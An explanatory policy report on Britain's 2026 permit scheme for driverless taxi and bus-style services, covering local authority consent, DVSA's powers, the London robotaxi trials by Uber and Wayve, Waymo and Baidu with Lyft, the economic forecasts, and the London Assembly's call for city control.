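For a taxi-like or PHV-like service, DVSA needs the consent of every licensing authority in whose area the service may carry passengers. For a bus-like service, it needs the consent of the body that franchises local buses, if there is one. Franchising means a public body decides which bus services run and contracts companies to provide them.

The Act classifies a service as if it had a human driver. If it would then need a taxi or PHV licence, the taxi and PHV rules on consent apply. DfT expects most services to resemble PHVs, with passengers booking through an app.

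1. **Early talks.** The company discusses its plans with the authority before applying. These talks are voluntary and have no time limit. The authority can explain what it will consider and ask for changes, such as fewer vehicles or different places to pick up passengers.
2. **The application.** The company applies to DVSA and describes these discussions. DVSA begins its assessment and may also speak informally to the authority.
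3. **The formal request.** When DVSA is content for the application to proceed, it asks the authority in writing for consent. The authority then has six weeks, counting the day of the request. If DVSA asked on Monday 11 January 2027, the period would end on Sunday 21 February.
4. **The answer.** The authority must answer yes or no to the service as described. It cannot give conditional consent, so it has to negotiate any changes before the formal request.
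5. **The result.** If the authority consents, DVSA finishes its assessment and may still refuse the permit. If the authority refuses and gives written reasons, the application ends. If it does not answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.

The rule that six weeks of silence counts as consent protects companies from authorities that delay a decision indefinitely. It also puts pressure on small licensing teams, which may never have dealt with a self-driving service. Six weeks should be manageable if an authority prepares during the early talks, but an authority that learns of the plans late could miss the deadline and consent without meaning to.

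#### What counts as a good reason?

The Act does not list acceptable reasons for refusal. Local authorities and developers asked DfT for examples of reasonable and unreasonable grounds, but the department replied that the Act gave it no power to set them. It said only that decisions, like those of any public body, must be "legal, fair, and reasonable".

DfT suggests matters that an authority might consider, including local transport policy, congestion, gaps in existing services, fares, what the vehicles will do between journeys, and the effect on the existing taxi and PHV market. A council could therefore take its taxi drivers' incomes into account, although a court might not accept a refusal meant only to protect those drivers from competition.

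Refusals based on safety are harder to judge. Developers feared that authorities would repeat the national tests, and DfT tells authorities that they don't need to assess how the vehicle drives. But many authorities told the consultation that they wanted reassurance about this. The Act does not forbid them from considering safety, so such a refusal could lead to a dispute over whether the authority had reasonable grounds to doubt VCA's assessment.

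The company has no specific right of appeal against a refusal, but it can use any complaints or review procedure the authority offers, or ask a court for judicial review. The court would consider only whether the decision was lawful. If the company won, the same authority would usually make the new decision, so good early talks are likely to help the company more than a strong legal case.

#### Consultation without a veto

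DVSA must also consult the traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks a permit would substantially affect. Traffic authorities, such as county councils and National Highways, are responsible for roads. They may raise problems with pick-up points, breakdowns or road closures. DVSA can respond by delaying the permit, adding conditions or refusing it, but it can also grant the permit despite their objections. DfT wants a national assessment of the effects on policing before DVSA grants any permit.

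### The same rules in three places

#### A robotaxi in London

Suppose a company wants to run 50 robotaxis in four inner London boroughs, with passengers booking by app. It needs consent only from Transport for London (TfL). DVSA must consult the boroughs, which are responsible for most of the streets the cars would use, but it doesn't need their consent. It must also consult TfL separately about the main roads TfL manages. Only TfL can stop the permit, although Connick, the DfT official who wrote to the London Assembly, described TfL and the boroughs together as having "a formal role".

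If TfL would accept 30 cars but not 50, it should say so during the early talks. Once DVSA has sent the formal request, TfL can only accept or reject all 50. If the company starts with 30 and later wants to add 20, DVSA must ask TfL for consent again, so TfL can also control the service's growth.

A service that crossed the London boundary would need consent from each neighbouring council in whose area it carried passengers. The Act requires consent only for journeys with passengers, so a company could keep its depot in a neighbouring district, and send empty cars to and from it, without that district's consent. DfT does not expect any pilot to cross authority boundaries.

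#### A bus-style service in Greater Manchester

An automated minibus that ran along a fixed route in Greater Manchester and charged each passenger a fare would probably count as a local bus service. Buses there are franchised, so DVSA would need consent from Transport for Greater Manchester. According to the Department for Transport, it and TfL were the only bus franchising authorities in Britain in March 2026. The six-week limit and the rule on silence are the same as for taxis.

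The minibus would not need consent if the local franchising scheme exempted services of that kind, so the company would have to check the scheme's terms before planning its application.

To run robotaxis in Greater Manchester, the same company would need consent from the councils that license taxis and private hire vehicles in the places it served, rather than from the transport body. One of its services could go ahead while the other was refused, even if both used the same software on the same roads.

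#### A bus-style service where there is no franchising

In a town without bus franchising, the minibus would not need local consent, so a council that opposed the service could only try to persuade DVSA to refuse the permit. DVSA would still have to consult the traffic authority and emergency services if it thought the permit would substantially affect them. DfT "strongly" encourages the company to talk to the local transport authority, and expects the service to support local arrangements such as tickets valid on several companies' buses.

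The same council could block a robotaxi by giving written reasons. Companies might therefore prefer to offer a shared minibus with fixed stops where they expect opposition. DfT will decide case by case which type a service resembles, based on which licence would suit it best if a person were driving, so a company could not avoid a council's veto just by calling its robotaxi a bus.

Part 5, as Parliament passed it in 2024, requires the consent of franchising bodies in England and Scotland but lists none for Wales. In England and Scotland, more places will have a veto over bus-like services as more authorities adopt franchising. A new franchising authority will not be able to reopen a permit that DVSA has already granted.

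### Changing, suspending or withdrawing a permit

Local authorities have less power after the service starts. They can refuse a change the company asks for, but they cannot withdraw their consent or suspend the service themselves.

| Type of change | What DVSA must do | The consenting authority's role |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks for a change, such as more vehicles | Ask for consent where the original permit needed it | Can refuse within six weeks, with written reasons |
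| DVSA wants to vary, suspend or withdraw the permit | Give notice and reasons, then consider replies before deciding | Can comment but not refuse |
| DVSA considers the case too urgent for that procedure | Suspend or temporarily vary the permit at once, then consider replies | Can comment afterwards |

DVSA can act without the company's agreement if the company breaks a permit condition, if its vehicles commit serious or repeated traffic infractions, or if several of them make the same mistake. Other grounds include serious safety concerns, serious or repeated disruption to traffic, and unacceptable delays to emergency workers. A traffic infraction is anything that would be an offence, or lead to a penalty charge, if a person had been in control, so DVSA can act on a red-light offence without identifying a driver.

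DVSA can also act if the company made an important false statement of fact in its application, even if the company believed it, or if something important that the company said it expected to happen did not. Local authorities could use these grounds to hold companies to their promises. For example, if a company assures TfL that its cars will return to a depot between journeys, TfL would be wise to have that promise written into the application, so that DVSA can act if the company breaks it.

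Of the 125 respondents who answered the question, 102 supported the urgent procedure. But several companies asked for a definition of "urgent", and one developer warned that a sudden suspension could threaten a business's survival. The government kept its proposal without adding a definition. One local authority feared that DVSA might not see a case as urgent when the council or police did, and it wanted local bodies to be able to stop a service immediately.

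DVSA cannot yet fine permit holders. Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026) records that the section on civil sanctions stayed out of force when the rest of Part 5 began on 15 May. DfT plans to introduce financial penalties with the full Act. One respondent argued that fines would suit minor offences, such as blocking a yellow box junction, better than changes to the permit. The criticism is fair because, although DVSA can warn a company informally, its formal powers all affect whether or how the service can run, and it may hesitate to use them for small breaches.

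#### Challenging DVSA

A company that disagrees with a DVSA decision can ask for an internal review within 28 days. The review can cover a refusal, condition, suspension or withdrawal, as well as the permit's area, vehicles and length. DVSA must acknowledge the request within 14 days and say when it expects to finish, but it has no deadline for the outcome. Local authorities have no equivalent right.

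Of the 120 respondents who answered the question, 74 supported this arrangement and 28 opposed it. Critics objected that DVSA would review its own decisions, whereas taxi and bus operators can appeal to independent bodies. A developer noted that the Law Commissions had recommended a right to go to a tribunal. DfT considered internal review proportionate for early deployments and said it would reconsider based on experience from the pilots. Its case is reasonable while there are few permits and little money at stake, but will be weaker when a suspension could stop hundreds of vehicles.

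### Scrutiny in the House of Lords

The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *2nd Report* (2026) came out on 22 May, three days after the committee decided to draw the regulations to the special attention of the House of Lords. The committee does this when it thinks members should look closely at new regulations. The regulations may be politically or legally important, or the committee may see a fault in the policy, the consultation or the government's explanation. Special attention does not suspend regulations or necessarily mean that the committee found them defective.

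Either House could still have rejected the regulations at that point, but neither could have amended them. If the regulations had been rejected and not replaced, DVSA could have gone on granting permits but would have had no power under Part 5 to suspend them. This is because the power to grant permits comes from the Act itself, but the Act allows permits to be suspended or withdrawn only in circumstances set out in regulations.

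## What operators have done since applications opened

By the start of December 2026, just over six months after applications opened, no driverless passenger service appeared to be running in Britain. Londoners could book rides in cars with self-driving software, but only with a licensed driver at the wheel. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reported this on 1 November, and no news of a permit had followed a month later.

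No vehicle seems to have been listed as self-driving either. The government's register, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), had no entries at the beginning of May, before applications opened. Since then, no operator appears to have announced a listing, which would be Britain's first.

Who has applied is less clear. In June, the London Assembly (2026), the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, described Uber, Wayve and Waymo in a call for evidence as seeking approval to carry passengers. On 3 September, Uber's Sarfraz Maredia said the process for getting approval to operate without a safety driver was "still playing out", according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Both descriptions could fit either early talks with officials or a complete application.

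### Uber and Wayve's supervised service

In late April, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported that Transport for London (TfL) had warned that no current autonomous vehicle met its standards for carrying paying passengers. On 5 August, Wayve announced that TfL had licensed some of its cars as private hire vehicles (PHVs), according to Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026).

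The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es, an ordinary production model, to which the companies have added small radar units and pods of cameras on the roof and mirrors. TfL said on 28 September that it had cleared these modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, each with a licensed driver responsible for it. It had not approved a driverless taxi, which would mean accepting the software as a replacement for the driver. That would be a much bigger step, and the difference may explain how TfL could license the cars a few months after its warning.

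Private hire rules require the operator, the driver and the vehicle to hold licences from the same authority. Ingham (2026) calls this the "triple-lock" in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*. Uber already ran a private hire business in London and could use licensed drivers, so it lacked only licensed cars until the August decision.

Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's transport committee, said the approval was for a year. In *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026), she called the decision "not entirely unexpected", because the companies had always planned to begin with a licensed driver. If the year runs from the August decision, the trial will end in August 2027. The government plans to bring in the permanent rules in the second half of that year, so Uber and Wayve may then have to choose between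 extending the supervised service and moving to a new system that has barely started.

More than 100,000 Londoners joined Uber's list of interested riders in the eight weeks before the licensing decision, according to CleanTechnica's *Wayve & Uber Can Now Deploy Robotaxis in London* (2026). Uber planned to offer rides to some of them first, and the full launch followed on 3 September.

#### How a ride works

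Uber may match someone who requests an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort with a Wayve car at no extra cost, but customers cannot order one directly. They can switch to a conventional car before it arrives. The passenger unlocks the doors and starts the trip from the Uber app. A screen inside, available in 64 languages, shows the car's planned path. Wayve (2026) gave these details in its launch announcement and said the cars would go anywhere in London except the airports.

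Passengers are unlikely to get a Wayve car. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) reports 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. That is one Wayve car for every 3,750 drivers, although not all of those drivers work at once.

The driver can take the steering wheel or brake if something goes wrong. According to The Next Web, Olivia Solon of Bloomberg rode in one of the cars in launch week and described the driver's hands still hovering over the wheel. The driver has good reason to stay alert, because the police could take action against them if the software ran a red light.

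#### What the trial can teach

This is legally a minicab service whose drivers let software do much of the driving, though the companies call it the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service. Wayve can use it to see how its system copes with awkward pick-ups, impatient passengers and journeys all over the city, which ordinary testing may not reproduce. It can then use the results in the safety case for a driverless pilot.

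The trial will not establish how safe the software is. If all 15 cars drove 100 miles every day for a year, they would cover about 550,000 miles, less than a fifth of the crash-free distance needed in the earlier example. A crash-free record would also be partly due to the drivers, who are there to prevent crashes. Figures on how often the drivers intervened, and what would probably have happened otherwise, would be more informative.

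The supervised service also cannot test what happens when only passengers are in the car. With a driver on board, operators do not have to find out whether a control room can calm a frightened passenger, or whether someone will shut a door that the last customer left open. The government set up the pilots partly to answer these questions.

### Why the companies did not use the permit

Uber and Wayve could start sooner under PHV licensing because it requires much less of the technology. A licensed driver is in charge, so the car needs neither a vehicle special order (VSO) to run unattended nor a listing as self-driving. As Connick told the Assembly, a company that wants to carry passengers in a trial must meet the usual licensing requirements. Uber and Wayve did so by using licensed cars and drivers.

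PHV licensing also required only one local decision. TfL decides whether to license the car, and it could approve a small trial without taking a position on driverless services. An automated passenger services (APS) permit would have required national assessments as well as TfL's consent, and a company that already qualified for PHV licences had little to gain from the permit while its cars still had drivers.

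During the trial, Uber must still find a driver for every car. The trial may help the companies improve the technology, but driverless taxis are attractive as a business because they avoid the cost of drivers, and the companies will need the permit before they can make that saving.

The Next Web reported on 4 September that no operator had completed "even stage one" of the permit process in London. This probably refers to the early talks and preliminary assessment in the Department for Transport's guidance, which come before officials accept an application for full review. The report suggests that no permit was close, but some companies may have applied and not yet finished these steps.

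### Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the most ambitious plan. It announced in October 2025 that it would run a fully autonomous service in London during 2026, with Moove managing the fleet (Moran, 2025, *Waymo is planning to run autonomous ridehailing in London*). By early January its vehicles were on the city's roads.

Waymo had 100 vehicles in London in June, according to the Assembly's call for evidence, more than six times the maximum for Uber and Wayve's trial. Waymo was testing them with a driver at the wheel and no passengers. A March photograph published with Stonham's April article appears to show that some were left-hand-drive Jaguars.

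Waymo has much more experience of driverless services than its rivals in London. By its own figures, it was providing about 500,000 paid rides a week in the United States with more than 3,000 vehicles. But Londonist's *Robotaxis*, a guide to the companies' plans, mentions that during Waymo's testing in London, cars woke residents of east London at night and one drove the wrong way down an underpass. These anecdotes cannot establish how well the system drives in general, though an assessor would want Waymo to explain an error like the second.

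Waymo could have followed Uber and Wayve by seeking private hire vehicle licences for supervised rides, but the service it has promised needs a permit. In August, Ingham still gave 2026 as Waymo's launch date. With less than a month of 2026 left and no sign of a permit, Waymo is very unlikely to meet that date.

### Baidu, Lyft and Freenow

The third group, the Chinese technology company Baidu and the American ride-hailing company Lyft, started later. Baidu supplies the cars and software through its robotaxi service, Apollo Go. Lyft's Freenow app already takes taxi bookings in London. The companies began testing in Brent, a borough in north-west London, on 28 July with safety operators on board. On 22 October they showed Baidu's RT6 robotaxi in London.

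They expect to offer public rides in 2027 but have not said whether those will be driverless, EconoTimes reported. That would determine which approvals they need and how soon they could start. They could take the same route as Uber and Wayve if they used licensed drivers, but for driverless rides they would have to wait for a permit, as Waymo is doing.

In January, *Uber and Lyft join Waymo in starting Robotaxi services in London* (Stonham, 2026) reported that Lyft would launch in 2026 and mentioned reports that Tesla was aiming for June. Tesla evidently missed that date, since Uber and Wayve's rides in September were the country's first.

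| Companies | Early plan for London | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Wayve | Autonomous rides in 2026 | Paid rides since 3 September, with a licensed driver in every car |
| Waymo | A fully autonomous service in 2026 | Testing with drivers, and preparing a commercial service |
| Baidu and Lyft | A robotaxi service in 2026 | Testing in Brent with safety operators; public rides expected in 2027 |

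### Why London, and why taxis?

These companies all plan to offer car rides in London, although the scheme also covers buses and the rest of Great Britain. Connick expected London to have a leading role in early deployments. The city is commercially attractive because it is one of the world's largest ride-hailing markets, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026).

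London is in other ways a hard place to start, because its streets are narrow and crowded and TfL can veto any taxi-like service. An automated minibus in a town without bus franchising would face no local veto, but none of the companies in the table has announced plans to enter Britain that way.

Operators' preference for London also matters to the government, which wants the pilots to inform national rules. If the first services all run there, a delay at TfL could hold up most of the evidence. That evidence will mostly be about booked cars in a dense city with good public transport, so it will be less useful for judging whether an automated bus could serve a village or a suburb where few buses run.

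### Why no driverless service has started

The government had promised pilots from spring 2026, but DfT did not open applications until 22 May. The formal request for TfL's consent alone can take six weeks, so opening that late made a driverless service in the spring almost impossible.

Accounts differ on what caused the later delay. According to Kersley, anonymous sources told the *Financial Times* that they blamed TfL, saying it had refused to produce the guidelines that companies needed. According to WorldPing's *London rollout of robotaxis delayed amid lack of guidance*, *The Guardian* reported that robotaxis were unlikely to reach London's streets in 2026 and mentioned both regulatory and technical obstacles. Uber and Wayve began supervised rides soon afterwards, so that forecast has held only for driverless cars.

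#### TfL's missing guidance

The complaint about TfL is well founded. In October, the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) confirmed that TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent, but had given no date. Companies therefore had to plan without knowing how many cars TfL might accept or what it would require for disabled passengers.

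This uncertainty makes applying risky because TfL cannot give conditional consent, so a wrong guess could end the application. Investors might reasonably hesitate to pay for a large fleet and a control room given that risk.

Political developments made TfL's consent look less likely. On the day the licensing decision became public, Russell said that her committee had many questions about protecting passengers and "would not be expecting TfL to give consent at this stage" to fully autonomous operation. The committee cannot decide for TfL, but her statement would have given companies little reason to hurry. By November, Sadiq Khan, the mayor, was also lobbying ministers for more control over automated vehicles. TfL may be reluctant to commit to detailed criteria while its powers are under discussion.

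Even so, a company can legally apply without the guidance, and TfL could not block a permit by staying silent. TfL also has no part in the VSO or the listing, so a company with a finished system could have asked the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) to assess its car while TfL worked on its criteria. If TfL were the only obstacle, one might expect at least one company to have a listed car waiting for a permit.

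#### Are the companies ready?

On the day applications opened, Wayve described its 2026 service as supervised. It may have chosen supervision because it expected trouble with the permit, or because it wanted more experience on London's streets before removing the driver.

Russell took a 15-minute trip in a Wayve car and found it "very smooth, really quite dull", according to Wright in *How will ‘robotaxis’ work in London?*. That is far too short to show that the system is safe without a driver, which would require almost all of its driving to be this uneventful. The Assembly's investigation also heard about hesitant vehicles and unexpected manoeuvres.

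Waymo already carries passengers without drivers in American cities, but it must still show that its system can follow British traffic law and handle London's streets, where it had been testing for less than a year. The Associated Press described the city's narrow, convoluted roads as a particular challenge for robotaxis.

Kersley spent two weeks speaking to current and former TfL insiders, the companies and researchers, and concluded that the causes were more complicated than earlier press reports had suggested. He pointed to infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology, and a struggle over the Green Party's power at City Hall. His account draws on a wider range of people than the anonymous briefings against TfL. Some of the people behind those briefings may have wanted to put pressure on TfL, but people inside TfL also had their own interest in how the story was told.

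Another cause is that the process is new and demanding. VCA must judge unfamiliar software against a standard that nobody knows how to measure precisely, and the first applicants have no earlier decisions to guide them. On launch day, Maredia could not say how long approval would take. Six months may be too short for a first application of this kind, even with a willing local authority and a capable system.

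The missing guidance probably explains some of the companies' caution about applying for permits, but it does not explain well why no car appears to have been listed. That suggests unfinished work by the companies, a slow national assessment, or both, and outsiders cannot easily tell which while applications remain private. If TfL published its criteria and several companies then quickly made formal requests for consent, the case that TfL had held them back would be stronger. If they kept adding supervised cars instead, their own lack of readiness would be the more likely explanation.

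## The case for starting now: ministers and the industry

Ministers and companies want driverless services on British roads before the permanent rules are finished. Officials can write rules for a robotaxi that breaks down in a tunnel, but until it happens they cannot be sure how passengers will react or how long help will take to arrive. In *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles*, the Department for Transport (DfT) said it would use evidence from pilots on busy streets to develop the regulations. Simon Lightwood, the roads minister, told an MP that the first pilots would be small and provide evidence before any wider rollout, according to TaxiPoint's *Government says self-driving taxi impact on local economies*. The small scale is part of the case for starting now, because a mistake would affect few people and officials could suspend the service.

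The second argument is that companies need to know they will be allowed to run a service before they invest in a fleet, a depot and a control room. DfT's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles said the permits would give businesses "regulatory confidence to invest". BusinessLDN (2026), which represents London employers, asked for "a clear route to market". techUK (2026), the technology industry's trade body, wants Transport for London (TfL) to tell operators early what it expects and to stay consistent with national guidelines, so that companies do not face different demands in each city.

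Supporters also hope that Britain will make the technology as well as use it. Wayve has developed its software in the UK for nearly a decade, and its vice-president Sarah Gates spoke of "revitalising the UK's industrial base". With a home market, a company like Wayve would gain paying customers and a driving record to show foreign regulators without moving its engineers abroad. For Waymo, an American company, the pilots are a chance to demonstrate the safety, accessibility and sustainability of its electric cars, according to Ben Loewenstein, its head of policy for the UK and Europe. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia described London as a natural place to start because the company has launched some of its biggest innovations there.

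Finally, supporters warn against delay. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the motor industry's trade body, argued in *Connected and Automated Mobility* (2023) that if Britain did nothing, investment and commercial services would go elsewhere. In earlier evidence to MPs, techUK had complained that the EU, France and Germany already had approval rules for highly automated vehicles. By May 2026, SMMT's chief executive, Mike Hawes, was calling Britain "a leading European market".

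A country that starts late may also have to accept rules written by others. That has partly happened already with the UN regulation behind DfT's vehicle assessment, but British officials would be able to contribute more to the guidance on interpreting that regulation if they had supervised a driverless service.

Ministers and companies also say the technology could give disabled people more independence and prevent collisions, 88% of which involve human error by the government's count. But their case for moving quickly relies heavily on economic growth, for which they cite large figures.

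### What the economic forecasts count

The Vehicle Certification Agency's web page *Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes an industry worth "up to £42 billion by 2035" that could create 38,000 jobs. Both figures come from Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. DfT's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles commissioned the forecast, and the researchers worked on it between February 2019 and February 2020. In DfT's May press release, Hawes used a different figure, £3.7 billion a year by 2040, from a study by the consultancy KPMG that SMMT published in 2023.

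| Figure | What it counts | Gross or net? | How much concerns passenger services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £42 billion in 2035 | A year's UK sales of vehicles that can drive themselves at least some of the time | Gross | The forecast gives no separate figure |
| 38,000 jobs in 2035 | Work on self-driving and connected technology, and in its supply chain | Net of jobs in making ordinary vehicles, but not of jobs lost elsewhere | The forecast gives no separate figure |
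| £3.7 billion a year by 2040 | The market for automation in buses, taxis and private hire | Gross | All of it |

#### The £42 billion

The exact figure, £41.7 billion, includes the full price of each vehicle. The technology that makes the vehicles connected and self-driving accounts for only £6.4 billion. Buyers would probably have spent much of the other £35 billion on ordinary vehicles. The total also includes private cars whose drivers must be ready to take over when asked, which have little to do with robotaxis.

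Calling this the worth of an industry is therefore misleading. Many of the vehicles and sensors would be imported. The researchers estimated that British firms making the technology would add £2.7 billion to the economy in 2035, and said only this part should count as additional.

The forecast already looks optimistic. In their central case, the Connected Places Catapult researchers expected UK sales of £1.5 billion in 2025, but the government's register of self-driving vehicles was still empty in May 2026. They also assumed that Britain and the rest of Europe would adopt the technology faster than North America. When they tested the opposite assumption, with North America pulling ahead after 2025, their UK forecast for 2035 fell to £17.8 billion. Waymo's half a million rides a week suggest that the second assumption was the better guess for passenger services, though private cars may follow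 a different path.

#### The 38,000 jobs

The government was more careful with its jobs figure. The figure combines 23,400 jobs in producing the technology with 14,600 in the supply chain. The researchers also expected 49,000 jobs in building the vehicles, but these would replace jobs in building conventional ones, so the government rightly left them out.

The 38,000 jobs are additional only in the sense that ordinary cars do not have these components, so making them would not take work away from existing car factories. The researchers did not subtract jobs that might disappear in taxi firms or insurance. They expected about 80% of the jobs in producing the technology to be in software, where many of the people hired would presumably have found other work. Their estimate of direct jobs ranged from 8,000 in the low scenario to 53,800 in the high one.

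However, the researchers did not count new services, so their forecast leaves out the people who would clean and maintain robotaxis or answer passengers' calls. techUK expects many new roles in fleet maintenance. The forecast therefore cannot show whether driverless passenger services would create more jobs than they removed.

#### The £3.7 billion

SMMT's figure is the most relevant to the pilots because it covers only passenger services on roads. KPMG interviewed and surveyed potential customers, estimated a market for each use of the technology, and added up the results. It put the market for passenger services at £100 million a year by 2030, £1.25 billion by 2035 and £3.65 billion by 2040. The 2040 figure is about 15% of the £24 billion KPMG expected across eight sectors, and much less than the £15.2 billion for deliveries and road freight.

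It is not entirely clear what customers would be buying. The report describes a market for the technology, whereas SMMT's press release called the figure "possible annual revenue" from using the technology in passenger services. Either way, the figure measures sales, not a gain to the economy. If someone spends £15 on a robotaxi instead of a minicab, robotaxi revenue rises by £15 but total spending on taxis stays the same.

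### Would an earlier start help British industry?

KPMG's researchers also estimated that self-driving technology would bring an annual benefit of £66 billion by 2040, counting private cars, lorries, farms and mines as well as passenger services. Nearly half of that is "welfare", such as the value people place on easier journeys and fewer accidents. In their model, adopting the technology a year earlier would raise the annual benefit in 2040 to £76 billion, and adopting it five years earlier would raise it to £111 billion.

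Very little of this increase would go to the companies that make the technology or to their suppliers. Their combined benefit stayed at £3 billion in every case, to the nearest billion. Most of the increase came from better journeys for private road users, whose benefit rose from £35 billion to £61 billion when adoption came five years earlier. The cost of extra vehicle use also rose, from £7 billion to £13 billion. SMMT's own study is therefore much stronger evidence that an early start would help travellers than that it would help British manufacturers.

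The home-market argument may still hold for some companies. Connected Places Catapult's researchers thought Britain's strength in software would help its firms win a large share of the domestic market, and that fast growth at home could persuade companies to locate production in Britain. Their most optimistic case, which assumed rapid growth and highly competitive British firms, had the technology creating 73,000 direct jobs. But foreign developers can apply for permits too. If Waymo or Baidu won most of the customers, Britain would gain jobs in running the fleets, but the companies would probably keep much of the software work abroad.

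It is also hard to tell how much investment depends on the permits. Government and industry jointly put more than £600 million into over 100 projects between 2015 and 2023, before the permits existed. SMMT listed other obstacles, including a shortage of software skills and British start-ups' difficulty raising money. It said a typical private funding round in the United States raises at least 15 to 20 times as much as a similar one in the UK. A company needs legal permission to build a driverless taxi business, so the permits remove one obstacle, but they do not solve the others.

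### The government's own assessment

DfT has also assessed the costs and benefits of the permit scheme itself, which are far smaller. It submitted a first version, called an options assessment, to the Regulatory Policy Committee in May 2025, and produced a final impact assessment dated 16 April 2026. The committee's *RPC opinion* (2026) concerns the first version, so its figures may differ from the final ones.

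The department began with seven options and shortlisted two: the guidance-based permit scheme it later adopted and a slower one set out fully in regulations. It put a monetary value on the costs of only the first. The committee said doing the same for the second would have made the two easier to compare.

DfT estimated a net cost of £2.1 million for the items it could quantify, which included the time businesses would spend learning the rules, the government's administrative costs, and fees. The direct cost to business was about £0.1 million a year over ten years. DfT expected the benefits to outweigh the costs, but did not put a value on better services for passengers, higher profits for operators, or innovation. It also acknowledged that existing taxi and private hire drivers, 84% of whom are self-employed, would face more competition.

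The negative total is weak evidence against the scheme, because administrative costs are much easier to estimate than the value of a service that does not exist yet. For the same reason, DfT based its conclusion that the country would gain overall on judgement rather than calculation. The committee pointed out that DfT could also have considered what companies would spend on buying and maintaining vehicles. It told DfT to reconsider its claim that the scheme would have no adverse distributional effects, since early pilots would probably benefit cities but not rural areas.

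#### What the "green" rating means

The Regulatory Policy Committee rated the options assessment "green", meaning fit for purpose. The rating applies to the evidence and analysis behind the case for regulation. The committee explains that its opinion does not cover "the policy itself", so a green rating does not mean that it thought driverless taxis were safe or worth having, or that it endorsed the forecasts of jobs and sales.

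The rating also does not cover the final impact assessment. When the Regulatory Policy Committee (2022) reviewed the Bill that became the 2024 Act, it noted that the costs to business were not yet quantified and expected to check them when DfT wrote the later regulations. But under the current framework, DfT did not have to send the April 2026 assessment back to the committee. An outside check on the final version would have been useful, because the committee had accepted the earlier analysis as sufficient before a consultation and had asked for more work afterwards.

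The opinion also came out too late for people responding to the consultation in summer 2025 to use it. The committee issued it on 26 June 2025, but it was not published until 23 April 2026, the day the government laid the regulations before Parliament.

### Can the pilots inform the 2027 rules?

The pilots should produce a good deal of information, and DfT will have much more of it than anyone else because operators must report incidents and mileage to its agencies. The public will mainly see the reports that permit holders must publish about their services, so a council in Leeds considering its first robotaxi might not learn about a near miss in London unless DfT or the operator chose to share it.

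DfT also has to learn from the reports. It planned to review the scheme mainly by measuring how many organisations deploy vehicles and on what scale. It also planned to talk to those organisations and to companies that had not used the scheme. These measures would show whether operators liked the permits, but not whether passengers waited longer or felt less safe. The Regulatory Policy Committee asked DfT to explain how it would assess passengers' safety and satisfaction without relying only on feedback from operators, and to consider unintended consequences.

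The biggest problem is the timetable. On 24 July, techUK said that TfL had pilot applications "now under consideration" and predicted self-driving passenger services in London in 2026. If TfL had already received a formal request for consent, it would have had to answer within six weeks, by early September, so techUK was probably referring to earlier talks. By December there was still no sign of a permit.

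The permit regulations came into force about seven and a half months after their consultation closed, which is a rough guide to how long the permanent regulations might take. If those took as long and came into force on 31 December 2027, their consultation would have to close in mid-May. If it also lasted ten weeks, DfT would have to publish its drafts in early March, when a pilot that started on 1 February would have been running for only five weeks. By mid-May, 50 cars driving 100 miles a day each would have covered about 520,000 miles, roughly a sixth of the crash-free distance needed in the earlier example to show that they were safer than careful drivers.

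Even this timetable may be too generous, because the permanent rules cover far more than the permit regulations did. DfT also finished consulting on the safety principles for authorising vehicles before any driverless pilot had started in Britain.

A pilot could expose some problems within a few weeks, without millions of miles of driving. It could show, for example, that police officers cannot reach the control room, or that a remote worker's advice arrives too late to clear a junction. DfT could deal with many such problems by changing its guidance. It has also promised annual reviews after the first one in 2027, and the later reviews could draw on much more evidence.

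The learning argument is therefore a good reason to run small pilots soon, but the pilots are unlikely to influence the first version of the permanent rules much. DfT could give them more influence by delaying those rules, but companies that want a clear legal route as soon as possible would have to wait longer.

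## The case for city control: London's politicians and transport planners

Many of London's politicians and transport planners accept that robotaxis may come, but want the city to decide how many there are, where they run and what they are for. In June, Thomas Ableman, a former director of strategy and innovation at TfL, told the London Assembly's transport committee that people always ask first whether the cars are safe, and so "move away from the question of whether they are useful". He wants TfL to work out where self-driving vehicles could improve transport and then hire companies to run them there, according to *Driverless taxis could make London's congestion crisis worse* (Visavadia, 2026).

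Ableman's model is Oslo, where self-driving vehicles carry the livery of Ruter, the public transport body. They work in the areas that public transport serves least and take people to railway and bus stations (CILT UK, *Former TfL director warns that driverless taxis could increase delays and congestion*, 2026). Keith Prince, a Conservative Assembly member, suggested trials in Havering and Redbridge, outer boroughs where residents often struggle to travel between suburbs. Both ideas differ from the companies' plan for London, a private hire service that goes wherever customers want.

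### The Assembly's investigation

The committee asked for written evidence and held public hearings. The experts at the first, on 9 June, were Ableman, two professors and a member of DfT's science advisory council, according to the London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026). Two TfL directors appeared on 14 July. The committee also heard from operators, the taxi and private hire trades, DfT, and experts from San Francisco and Oslo, and it commissioned a poll of Londoners.

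In its October report, the committee said it had "not currently heard sufficient evidence to persuade it that London should welcome" these services. Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, calls this the committee's key conclusion. The committee found "considerable uncertainty" about many of the claimed benefits and expects the companies to make their case, but it did not find that robotaxis would harm London.

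It is reasonable to ask a business that wants to use crowded public streets to show the benefits. But some of the missing evidence can only come from running a service in London, so a city that refused every pilot until the benefits were proven would never get it. The committee set out what TfL should consider when deciding whether to consent, and did not recommend refusing every pilot until then.

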